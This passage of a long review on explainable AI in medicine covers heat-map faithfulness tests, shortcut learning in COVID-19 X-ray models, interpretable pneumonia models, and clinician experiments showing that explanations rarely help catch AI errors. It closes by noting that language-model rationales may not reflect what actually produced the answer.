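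When the researchers painted image patches black, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and a random order scored 0.355, so the map seemed almost worthless. When they instead removed the patches from the network's computation, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random order 0.512. They prefer the second method because blacked-out patches create images unlike any the network was trained on, and its confidence may drop sharply for that reason alone. A vendor could make the same map look useless or quite good by choosing the test.

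Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. They covered each small square of a chest X-ray in turn, recorded how much the answer shifted, and compared the results with heat maps of the model's attention (the weights that control how much it draws on each part of the image). For Google's MedGemma models and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL, the correlation was slightly negative, between −0.05 and −0.17. A third model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation of 0.14, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. On a second set of X-rays, MedGemma's correlation was close to zero. The safest conclusion is that these heat maps are almost unrelated to what drove the answers.

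Two conventional X-ray classifiers did better in the same study, *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026). Their maps matched radiologists' outlines more closely than expected by chance, but the maps' correlations with the covering test were only 0.21 and 0.17.

### Can a map warn of a wrong answer?

A heat map would be most useful at the bedside if it could reveal that a particular output is wrong. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false alarms. The researchers measured how strongly each flag's heat map concentrated on the area of the lungs and heart, because a map that strays outside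 it might indicate a mistake.

The concentration of the explanation maps rarely helped to spot errors, and adding it to the network's own confidence never raised the AUC for spotting them by more than 0.011. In Hanoi, 57% of one network's flags were wrong. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence margin reduced this to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it to 50%. At the hospital where the network was trained, selecting flags by map concentration was slightly worse than keeping them all.

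The maps had passed the weight-scrambling test. Chapagai and colleagues also point out that, for networks of a common design, one type of heat map is an exact rearrangement of the score. Such a map is perfectly faithful, so it cannot independently check the score.

Their measure is crude, because a map centred on the wrong lung counts the same as one centred on the tumour. A radiologist might notice the difference, but only experiments with radiologists can show whether they do.

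### What the critics concluded

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, had already warned that failures of explanation methods can cause problems in decisions about individual patients. They cautioned against requiring explainability in clinical systems. Instead, they recommended rigorous testing, on the developers' own data and elsewhere, as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. Their advice applies while suitable explanation methods are lacking, so better methods could change it.

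Babic and colleagues object to the basic design of many post hoc explanations, in which a second, simpler model learns to imitate the black box. The imitation cannot be perfect, since a perfect one could replace the original. Changing a few pixels can also produce a very different explanation, and nobody may be able to say why. A hospital investigating an error in a system with several black-box components may have to piece together several partial explanations, each of which could be misleading.

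The point about imitation applies to LIME, but less well to gradients and Shapley values, because software calculates those from the black box itself. The trouble with these methods is more often that they provide narrower information than the doctor wants. For example, a gradient correctly shows how the model's output would change if one pixel were slightly brighter, but the doctor wants to know whether the patient has pneumonia.

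Babic and colleagues make an exception for researchers, who may use many approximations of a black box to generate hypotheses they can test. The best evidence for explanation methods comes from this kind of research.

### How researchers exposed the COVID-19 shortcuts

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks and investigated how they worked. In the training data, the images of infected patients came from an online collection of figures from scientific papers and websites, while those of uninfected patients came from one American hospital. A network could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources to tell infected from uninfected patients.

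Ordinary testing first revealed a problem when the networks lost half of their performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then produced heat maps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted the letters marking the left or right side of the body, arrows drawn on the image, and the image's edges. They also trained a second type of network to turn negative X-rays into positive ones and vice versa. It changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also added and removed the side markers.

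They then tested these leads by swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the markers, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the patient's collarbones to the top of the image also raised the odds. They concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease.

DeGrave and colleagues argue that developers should have to use explanation methods before a system reaches patients. They give a good reason why testing at another hospital may not be enough. A network can recognise a patient's sex and position in X-rays from many hospitals. If either is linked to COVID-19 at both the training hospital and the test hospital, a network that uses it will do well at both without recognising the disease. The heat maps only suggested where to look, though, and the researchers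 needed the marker swaps to prove their case.

Heat maps are also a poor way to find shortcuts that affect the whole image, such as its sharpness, because there is no particular region to highlight. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models built to respond to one property of an image, such as its sharpness or contrast. In one public set of COVID-19 X-rays, these properties alone could help separate infected from uninfected patients. Three sets compiled by medical professionals did not have this problem.

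Developers now also look inside networks. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines one small component of a chest X-ray model. In 123 of 200 images, this component concentrated on a corner of the picture instead of the lungs. In one image, 35% of its attention went to the patch with the printed text "D CLINO", 68 times the share that patch would have received if attention had been spread evenly. This is a strong reason to investigate whether the text affects a diagnosis, but to find out, a developer would have to cover the text and run the model again.

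### The developer's use and the doctor's

The tests on heat maps and the COVID-19 study are compatible, because developers and doctors use explanations differently. A developer can look at hundreds of maps, notice that many highlight the same corner, edit the images and retrain the model. A false lead wastes a few hours of her time. A doctor has one map for one patient, has to decide soon, and usually cannot edit the image and rerun the system, so a misleading map may result in the wrong treatment.

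The developer and the doctor also need different things from a map. The developer is looking for a recurring fault, so a method that is right somewhat more often than chance can still reveal it across many images. The doctor needs to know whether a particular output is wrong, and the maps in Chapagai and colleagues' study failed to show that.

In the essay *Beyond Explainability*, Hackstadt (2026), a computer science student, would allow post hoc methods for auditing whole models but never for explaining individual predictions to patients. That ban is too strict for systems that use patient records. In the earlier example of the stroke patient, the doctor only had to see that the program had counted an operation that never took place, so the exact shares did not matter. A heat map seldom gives a doctor anything so easy to check.

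### Rudin's alternative

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. She reasoned that an explanation that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user does not know which cases are wrong. Interpretable models avoid this problem because they do not need a separate explanation.

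Rudin also rejected the common belief that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. She thinks very different methods often perform about equally well when the inputs are meaningful measurements, such as age or blood pressure. If many models are nearly tied for best, some of them are probably simple. Developers who can read a model also notice and correct mistakes in their data, which may lead to a more accurate model.

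She suggested that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well. A milder version would require developers to report how accurate an interpretable alternative is. A hospital could then see how much accuracy it would gain from a black box. Now it often has to take the vendor's word that the complexity is necessary.

### The pneumonia model

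An American project first found the misleading asthma pattern in the pneumonia records in the mid-1990s. It was comparing ways of predicting which patients would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of records, they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs.

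The project also tested a less accurate system that learned readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers asked the doctors about this rule. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real, because these patients usually received intensive care. The records contained the result of that care, but no input to the model showed who had received it.

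If the neural network had learned the same pattern, it might have recommended sending these patients home. The team knew several ways to correct this, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but they rejected the network because they did not know what else it had learned. It might also have rated pregnant women as low-risk, for example, if they too had received more intensive care. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could see that weight and change it.

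In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the records of 14,199 of these patients with a newer kind of readable model. It adds up separate contributions from single inputs and from a few pairs:

score = base + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + g₁(age, cancer) + …

Each contribution can be viewed as a graph or a small coloured grid. If the two-input sepsis model had this form, the combined effect of lactate and blood pressure would appear as a separate term instead of being included in their individual shares.

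The asthma graph again showed a lower risk. Caruana and colleagues could repair the model by deleting the graph or redrawing it so that asthma raised the score. This is safer than retraining the model without the asthma data, since the new model might learn the same pattern from wheezing. But the records contain too few patients with asthma who went without the extra care to show how high the redrawn line should be, so doctors have to set it from their own knowledge. The repaired model may look less accurate on the old records, because patients with asthma did well in them.

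In other graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to protect patients, perhaps because these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. In slides from a later talk, Caruana (2022) adds heart disease and notes, much as London does, that the unrepaired model suits some uses, such as health insurance. Reading the model revealed these patterns, but recognising them as dangerous took medical knowledge. Everyone on the project knew that asthma was bad for the lungs, but they might have mistaken a misleading pattern in an obscure blood test for a discovery.

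### What does a readable model cost in accuracy?

Caruana and colleagues compared five types of model on the pneumonia records and on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The figures are AUCs.

| Model | Readable | Death from pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
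| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model with pairs was the most accurate on the first task and practically tied for first on the second. The simplest readable model was the least accurate on both, so the kind of readable model matters. These results are more than ten years old, and the table includes no neural network. They show that a readable model can match strong black boxes on hospital records, but not that it always will. In the 1990s, the neural network beat logistic regression by 0.09 on one set of pneumonia records and by only about 0.02 on the other.

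People still disagree about how common the trade-off between transparency and accuracy is. In March 2026, Ankolekar warned that demands for transparency can push developers towards simpler models with lower diagnostic accuracy, while Hackstadt wrote that recent research had found the loss to be small in clinical settings or had rejected the idea of a trade-off altogether. Babic and colleagues, who oppose a general requirement for explanations, accept that simple models are often as accurate as complex ones when the inputs are a modest number of meaningful entries from a patient's record, but they expect a real loss with images and genetic sequences.

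An image has no ready-made inputs like age or asthma. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a model that gave every pixel a fixed weight would be readable but wouldn't usefully explain the diagnosis. Developers have therefore tried to make neural networks partly readable. *MedicalPatchNet*, for chest X-rays, builds its answer from separate patches of the image, so people can see which patches contributed without using a separate explanation method. This removes the doubt about faithfulness that applies to Grad-CAM. But a neural network still processes each patch, and the reader can't tell what in the patch counted as evidence. Some findings, such as an enlarged heart, may also be hard to assess from separate patches.

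Readable models are even less suited to text. A developer can build one that looks for certain words in a doctor's notes, but it may confuse "fever" with "no fever" unless someone writes a rule for that, and notes contain thousands of similar cases. No short set of rules comes close to producing the open-ended advice doctors now get from language models, so a hospital that insisted on a readable model would have to do without that tool.

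### Who can read a readable model?

The pneumonia model has 56 terms, 46 for single inputs and 10 for pairs of inputs. Caruana and colleagues would present them as a scrollable list of graphs, with notes on how staff measure each value and what counts as normal. A team could go through that list in an afternoon. The readmission data had thousands of attributes. A person could read any one graph from a model built on them, but nobody could keep all the graphs in mind.

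Even a single graph can mislead. In the pneumonia data, no patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120 beats per minute, because the people who compiled the records entered normal values as zero, as they did for 91% of patients. On the model's graph, heart rate appears to make no difference in that range. A doctor who knew a lot about hearts but not how the hospital coded its data could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Babic and colleagues similarly point out that people without some statistical training can misread regressions.

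The task is easier for one patient, because the doctor needs only the few terms that contributed most to the score. Unlike SHAP's shares, these terms are part of the model's actual calculation. She can see that asthma lowered the score, and she may know enough to distrust it. But if the developers had gone through the graphs with doctors before releasing the model, she would not have to catch that mistake while treating a patient.

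## Do explanations help clinicians catch the system's mistakes?

Developers will miss some faults, so the safety argument for explanations depends on whether clinicians notice those faults. Researchers have tested this by giving clinicians advice that is sometimes wrong.

### What a fair test needs

To show whether explanations help clinicians catch mistakes, a study must include cases in which the AI is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the study included only cases in which the advice was correct. A fair test also needs a group of clinicians who see the advice without an explanation. If researchers compare explained advice only with no AI, the whole benefit may come from the advice itself.

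The researchers also have to report results for right and wrong advice separately. Suppose an AI system is right in 90 of 100 cases, and clinicians who reject its advice reach the right answer 70% of the time. Without explanations, they accept 80% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice. With explanations, they accept 90% of each.

| Out of 100 cases | 80% accepted | 90% accepted |
|---|---|---|
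| Right advice, accepted | 72 | 81 |
| Right advice, set aside, clinician right anyway | 12.6 | 6.3 |
| Wrong advice, set aside, clinician right | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| All correct decisions | 86 | 88 |

Average accuracy rises by two points, yet the clinicians put right only half as many of the AI's errors. If *a* is the share of advice they accept, then:

correct decisions = 70 + 20*a*

AI errors put right = 7 × (1 − *a*)

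Accuracy is therefore highest, at 90, when clinicians accept everything and correct nothing.

If an explanation worked as its supporters hope, it would make clinicians more suspicious of wrong advice only. If they still accepted 80% of the right advice but only 40% of the wrong advice, they would make 88.8 correct decisions and fix 4.2 errors. An experiment that measured only average accuracy could hardly distinguish this explanation from the one that halved the number of errors clinicians caught.

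A hospital might still prefer 88 correct decisions to 86. But the explanation would help by making clinicians more likely to follow the system's advice, so the hospital could rely on them less to catch errors.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with written explanations. The explanations raised the share of right advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not measurably change how often they overrode wrong advice. The researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

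A combined score can hide over-reliance on the system. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites a study in which explanations improved a score that combined accepting correct recommendations with rejecting incorrect ones. It also lists that study among three that found signs of over-reliance or related biases.

### How often do clinicians follow wrong advice?

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured automation bias. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting ratings, but the system was simulated. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct so that the product would seem credible, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

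Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the system's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The figure fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. The experiment did not test whether explanations would have helped, but it shows that there was a lot of room for improvement. The system's error rate was high for a commercial product, though frequent errors should if anything have made the radiologists more suspicious.

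Experience gave more protection against the AI's mistakes in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called 19 unremarkable both with and without the AI.

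Clinicians may follow a system's incorrect advice even after being warned that the system is unreliable, as they did in a chest X-ray study cited in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*.

### What reviews from 2026 found

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 34 that explicitly measured effects on diagnostic decisions, 23 reported a benefit, 6 had mixed results, 4 found no effect and 1 found harm.

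Some of that benefit came from the AI rather than the explanations. In one of the studies counted as positive, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with AI but no heat maps, and 88.5% with both. The 0.8-point difference between AI with and without heat maps was not statistically significant.

Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases that the AI had got wrong. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians agreed with the AI on 86% of deliberately misclassified cases. In the other, 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed. The median number of clinicians across all 51 studies was 10, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of the 51 as having a low risk of bias.

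Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies with at least 30 participants in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. Thirteen of these studies measured whether explanations changed clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. In three studies, explanations were more likely to lower performance when the AI was wrong, because they persuaded clinicians to accept bad recommendations.

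Jackson and colleagues' less favourable count is probably closer to the truth, because small studies more easily produce large effects by chance. But counting studies gives an experiment with 30 doctors the same weight as one with 400, and "no effect" may only mean that a study was too small to detect one. The individual experiments are more informative.

### Wrong advice, with and without reasons

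*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, is the largest of the main experiments. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without, according to the magazine The Hospitalist. The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. The explanations were heat maps on the patients' chest X-rays.

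Some of the predictions came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One version tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. A heat map that highlighted something irrelevant to pneumonia could have revealed the bias.

The unbiased model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points over the clinicians' own baseline, and by 4.4 points when they also saw heat maps. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by about 9 points with them. This 2.3-point difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heat maps may have helped somewhat, but accuracy remained well below the baseline. In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour still called for better tools that explain a model's decisions in a way clinicians can understand.

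*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) tested written explanations on 220 clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, who chose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician saw 5 cases without advice, 8 with a good recommendation and 4 with a poor one. Some recommendations came without an explanation, and others came with a list of four features from the patient's history, a rule of thumb (such as favouring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia), or a placebo explanation, which said only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes.

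Five experts had rated each drug for each patient as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the clinician's score was the rating of the drug she chose. The average scores were low throughout:

| What the clinician saw | Good recommendation | Poor recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| List of features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rule of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

In Jacobs and colleagues' study, clinicians averaged 0.357 without any advice. They scored significantly lower, at 0.262, when given a poor recommendation with a list of features, so the list did not protect them from bad advice. This does not prove that the list did harm, because poor recommendations without a reason also lowered scores, to 0.298. The fair comparison is between the two kinds of poor recommendation, and that difference was not significant. Their 95% confidence intervals, 0.214 to 0.310 with the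 list and 0.250 to 0.345 without it, overlap widely.

In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster, Mahmood and Saria worked with several radiologists to compare two kinds of explanation for chest X-rays. Local explanations highlighted the important parts of the image, while global ones showed similar images from earlier cases. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global*, 220 physicians each read eight cases with advice from a simulated assistant. When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, they were correct 23.6% and 26.1% of the time. Compared with showing similar images, highlighting therefore helped physicians accept good advice but did not help them reject bad advice. No group received advice without an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether either kind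 was better than none.

In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), about half of the physicians trusted false AI diagnoses, and heat maps led to the most false diagnoses. A box around the finding with a written report was the most effective combination, but 32% of diagnoses made with it were still false and another 20% were partly false.

### Two studies of melanoma

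Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, used explanations written by dermatologists to train a system that highlights an area of an image and names the features it detected there, such as white lines or an off-centre patch without structure. Clinicians diagnosed images of skin lesions in three phases, first without the AI, then with its diagnosis, and finally with both its diagnosis and its reasons.

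The clinicians' balanced accuracy (the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles they identified correctly) rose from 66.2% to 72.3% with the AI. It reached 73.2% with explanations, but the extra 0.9 points could easily be due to chance. The 116 clinicians in the last two phases agreed with the AI slightly more often when it provided explanations. Their agreement with its wrong diagnoses rose from 63% to 67.9% (an increase of 4.8 points, confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9). As in the invented example, average accuracy rose slightly while clinicians missed more of the AI's errors, although neither change was statistically significant. A reanalysis in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also found that explained advice was no better than plain advice for these dermatologists.

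A year later, the same research group reported a better result in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025). The accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with plain AI to 82.7% with explanations, a statistically significant gain. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

The researchers suggest several reasons for the difference. The later system was more accurate, and it showed only its highest-confidence explanation, whereas the earlier one showed all of them, including doubtful ones. The dermatologists also no longer had to rate their confidence and trust after every image. These reasons are plausible, and vendors could easily show fewer explanations.

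But the dermatologists always saw the images first with the AI's advice alone and then with explanations, so some of the gain may have come from looking at the same lesion twice. The researchers reply that doctors rarely remember medical images, citing studies from radiology. Even so, participants may have become more practised or more careful during the study. The main result also combines cases where the system was right with cases where it was wrong. In the readings with eye-tracking data, dermatologists disagreed with the system 109 times out of 753 without explanations and 95 times with them, so some of the benefit may have come from following a good system more often.

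### How far do explanations move a decision?

Many treatment decisions have no agreed right answer. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) studied how 86 intensive care doctors prescribed fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. Each doctor worked through 16 cases. In each case, they saw no advice, other doctors' doses, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with a list of the features behind it.

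The researchers measured how far each kind of advice moved the dose from what doctors prescribed without it. The AI's advice moved the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour without the list of features and 85 with it. The shift in vasopressor dose was the same with or without the list. The list did not make the advice more persuasive, so this experiment does not support the fear that any explanation will increase compliance. It cannot show whether the list would have helped doctors to reject a dangerous dose.

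In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues tried to measure directly whether clinicians relied on a model appropriately. Ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. They worked first alone, then with the model's estimate, and finally with an explanation that compared parts of the image with images the model had learned from. The researchers counted reliance as appropriate if a clinician used the model's estimate when it was better than her own, or ignored it when it was worse.

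The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate. Adding the explanation lowered it to 14.3 and raised appropriate reliance from 65.8% to 69.2%, but neither change was significant, which is unsurprising with ten participants. Individual responses varied widely. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% after she saw explanations, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Age, experience and earlier opinions about AI did not predict who would do better.

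The table brings the main experiments together. Unless it says otherwise, the first figure is with the explanation and the second is without it.

| Study | Clinicians and task | Explanation | Overall, or when advice was right | When advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 hospital clinicians, causes of respiratory failure | Heat maps | Right: +4.4 points against +2.9, compared with no AI | About −9 points against −11.3; difference not significant |
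| Jacobs and colleagues | 220 prescribers, antidepressants | List of features | Right: score of 0.397 against 0.394 | Score of 0.262 against 0.298; not significant |
| Nagendran and colleagues | 86 intensive care doctors, drug and fluid doses | List of features | Overall: fluid dose moved 85 ml an hour against 90 | Not tested |
| Chanda and colleagues (2024) | 116 clinicians, melanoma | Named features and their location | Overall: 73.2% accuracy against 72.3%; not significant | Agreed with 67.9% of errors against 63%; not significant |
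| Chanda and colleagues (2025) | 76 dermatologists, melanoma | One named feature and its location | Overall: 82.7% accuracy against 79.9%; significant | Main result not split |
| Prinster and colleagues | 220 physicians, chest X-rays | Highlighted areas, compared with similar past images | Right: 92.8% accuracy against 85.3% | 23.6% accuracy against 26.1% |
| Nicolson and colleagues | 10 clinicians, age of a fetus | Comparison with past images | Overall: error of 14.3 days against 15.7; not significant | Appropriate reliance, right and wrong together: 69.2% against 65.8%; not significant |
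| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists, mammograms | Effect not tested | Right: about 80% to 82% of ratings correct | 20% to 46% correct, depending on experience |

Explanations did not produce a statistically significant improvement in catching errors in any of these experiments. The evidence that they make matters worse is also weak, since the unfavourable differences in the table could be due to chance. Explanations may have small effects in either direction, but the experiments have not shown the large protective effect that the safety argument depends on.

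### Trust, confidence and speed

Explanations have a clearer effect on clinicians' trust and confidence than on their accuracy. In Chanda and colleagues' 2024 study, trust in the system rose by 17.5% and confidence in the diagnosis by 12.3%, while accuracy barely changed. Ud Din and colleagues found that 24 of the 33 studies that explicitly measured trust reported an increase. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79% of acute care respondents said that understanding how AI produces its outputs increases their trust.

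More trust is good only if the system is reliable. Jackson and colleagues found four studies in which explanations raised trust or similar attitudes, three in which they lowered them and three with no effect. Some of the decreases happened when the AI was explaining incorrect advice, which is when trust should fall. A vendor that judged explanations by average trust would wrongly count those decreases as failures.

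Clinicians' opinions of an explanation also don't reliably show how it affects their decisions. In Nagendran and colleagues' study of intensive care doctors, those who found explanations useful did not follow explained advice more closely than the others. In *Care to Explain?*, the kind of explanation changed what physicians did but had no significant effect on how useful they said the AI was. Nicolson and colleagues found that clinicians who called the explanations helpful had improved more, but the study had only ten participants, who gave their opinions after finishing the task. A hospital that wants to know whether explanations work should measure their effect on clinicians' decisions rather than rely on a satisfaction survey.

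The effect of explanations on speed varies between studies. Doctors in Nagendran and colleagues' study took about 80 seconds per case with or without explanations. Clinicians in Nicolson and colleagues' study took 17.2 seconds per image without them and 19.6 with them, not a significant difference. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* reports that physicians spent less time considering the advice, and were more likely to follow it, when chest X-rays were highlighted. Prinster and colleagues found that this quicker acceptance or rejection, which they call "simple trust", occurred whether or not the advice was correct. When the advice is wrong, physicians may be saving time by skipping the check that would have exposed the mistake.

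### Why might clinicians miss the warning?

Clinicians may hardly look at the explanation. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, intensive care doctors examined a mannequin in a simulated ward and prescribed treatment for sepsis before and after seeing an AI recommendation, which was sometimes unsafe. They looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, so they seem to have noticed that something was wrong. But they did not pay appreciably more attention to the explanations beside the unsafe recommendations. Doctors who doubt a recommendation may find it more natural to go back to the patient's chart than to study the explanation.

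Clinicians who do read an explanation may take its plausibility as proof that the AI is right. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment outside medicine in which explanations made people follow advice more closely, but good explanations had no more influence than poor ones. The mere presence of a reason may have reassured people. Chanda and colleagues describe how this could happen with a heat map. If the map highlights the lower left of a mole and the dermatologist finds something suspicious there, she will assume that the AI detected the same thing, although she supplied that reason herself and the match may be a coincidence.

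Clinicians also tend to judge a system by whether it reasons as they do. In Chanda and colleagues' 2024 study, when doctors and the system both diagnosed melanoma, the doctors trusted it somewhat more if it had named the same features they had. This test is sensible when the doctor's reasoning is sound, but a system that makes the same mistake as the doctor will seem especially trustworthy.

A more basic problem is that explanations often look alike for right and wrong outputs. Suppose a system is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, and its heat map looks odd in 3 of those 10 and in 18 of the 90 it gets right. A doctor who questioned every odd-looking map would have to investigate 21 cases to find 3 errors, and would still miss the other 7. She would soon, and reasonably, learn to ignore odd maps. The heat maps that Chapagai and colleagues tested at hospitals in America and Vietnam were not much better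 than this at separating right outputs from wrong ones. More training in reading the maps would not help if they do not contain the information needed to tell the two apart.

Using an explanation to find an error also takes knowledge the clinician may lack. For example, she must be able to tell a rib from a tumour to see that a highlighted shadow is a harmless rib. Inexperienced readers, who followed wrong advice most readily in the mammography and aneurysm studies, are least able to do this. Yet *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites research by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians gained most from explanations and experts did not gain significantly. These findings are compatible because an explanation that teaches a beginner where to look can help her when the AI is right and mislead her when it is wrong.

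Time pressure probably makes these problems worse, because a doctor with a full waiting room has good reason to accept an explanation and move on. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* links over-reliance both to time pressure and to explanations that clinicians find highly reassuring.

### When have explanations helped?

In the two studies with positive safety results in Ud Din and colleagues' review, researchers designed the explanations to make the system's advice harder to accept, rather than simply adding a heat map to a diagnosis. One study used "frictional" AI, which deliberately slows the user down, and the other used "judicial" explanations, which present contrasting arguments. A doctor who reads arguments for and against a fracture has to decide between them, so she cannot assume the advice is right just because it comes with a reason.

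Research outside medicine supports this approach. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which explanations that showed where and why an AI might fail improved people's decisions more than general accounts of its reasoning. It also cites work in which people relied less on the AI when they had to engage with an explanation before deciding. These studies used easier tasks and different participants, so the size of the benefit may differ in hospitals.

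An explanation can also help if it matches the kind of error that clinicians need to find. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* describes interviews with radiologists about software that determines how far a cancer has spread. One kind of explanation let them check each lesion the software had found, so they could spot a false one, but it didn't show how the software had combined the lesions into a stage. The radiologists most trusted an explanation that followed their own reasoning, but they found it more demanding to read. A hospital would have to test the software to learn which errors it tends to make before it could choose the right explanation.

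### From written cases to a ward

Most of these experiments used vignettes, which are short written cases or images that clinicians judge on a screen. Of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review, only 2 took place in real clinical settings, and 12 used simulated AI. With vignettes, researchers can show every participant the same case and give deliberately wrong, even dangerous, advice, which would be unethical if the doctor were treating a real patient.

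The results may still differ from what happens in a hospital. Jacobs and colleagues made a third of their recommendations wrong and told participants that each recommendation came from a different model. Clinicians could not learn how reliable any one system was, as they might over months of use. Months of use could make doctors better at catching mistakes, if they learn the system's weaknesses, or worse, if they stop checking it. Participants in an online study also bear no responsibility for what happens to the patient, and some may have answered carelessly.

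In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, doctors treated simulated patients and changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials after seeing the AI's suggestion. Ud Din and colleagues found one study that tested explanations during real care. In that study, 45 emergency physicians received predictions from an accurate system, with heat maps explaining them, and did not change their diagnoses. The explanations caused no visible harm, but neither they nor the predictions benefited patients.

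Vignettes may also underestimate how much a list of inputs helps. On a ward, the list can prompt a doctor to repeat a measurement or correct the record, as in the earlier sepsis and stroke examples, but in a vignette she can only reread the facts she is given. None of the experiments in the table included a false entry in a patient's record for clinicians to find, although a list of inputs would be most likely to expose a mistake of this kind.

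## Can clinicians rely on the reasons a language model gives?

Language models changed the debate about explainability because they give reasons in ordinary sentences when asked. If a doctor asks one why it ruled out pneumonia, it will write a paragraph about the clear X-ray and the normal temperature. That paragraph can be true and well argued without being the reason for the model's answer, even though it looks like an easy way to meet the WHO's explainability principle, which its 2024 guidance extends to these models.

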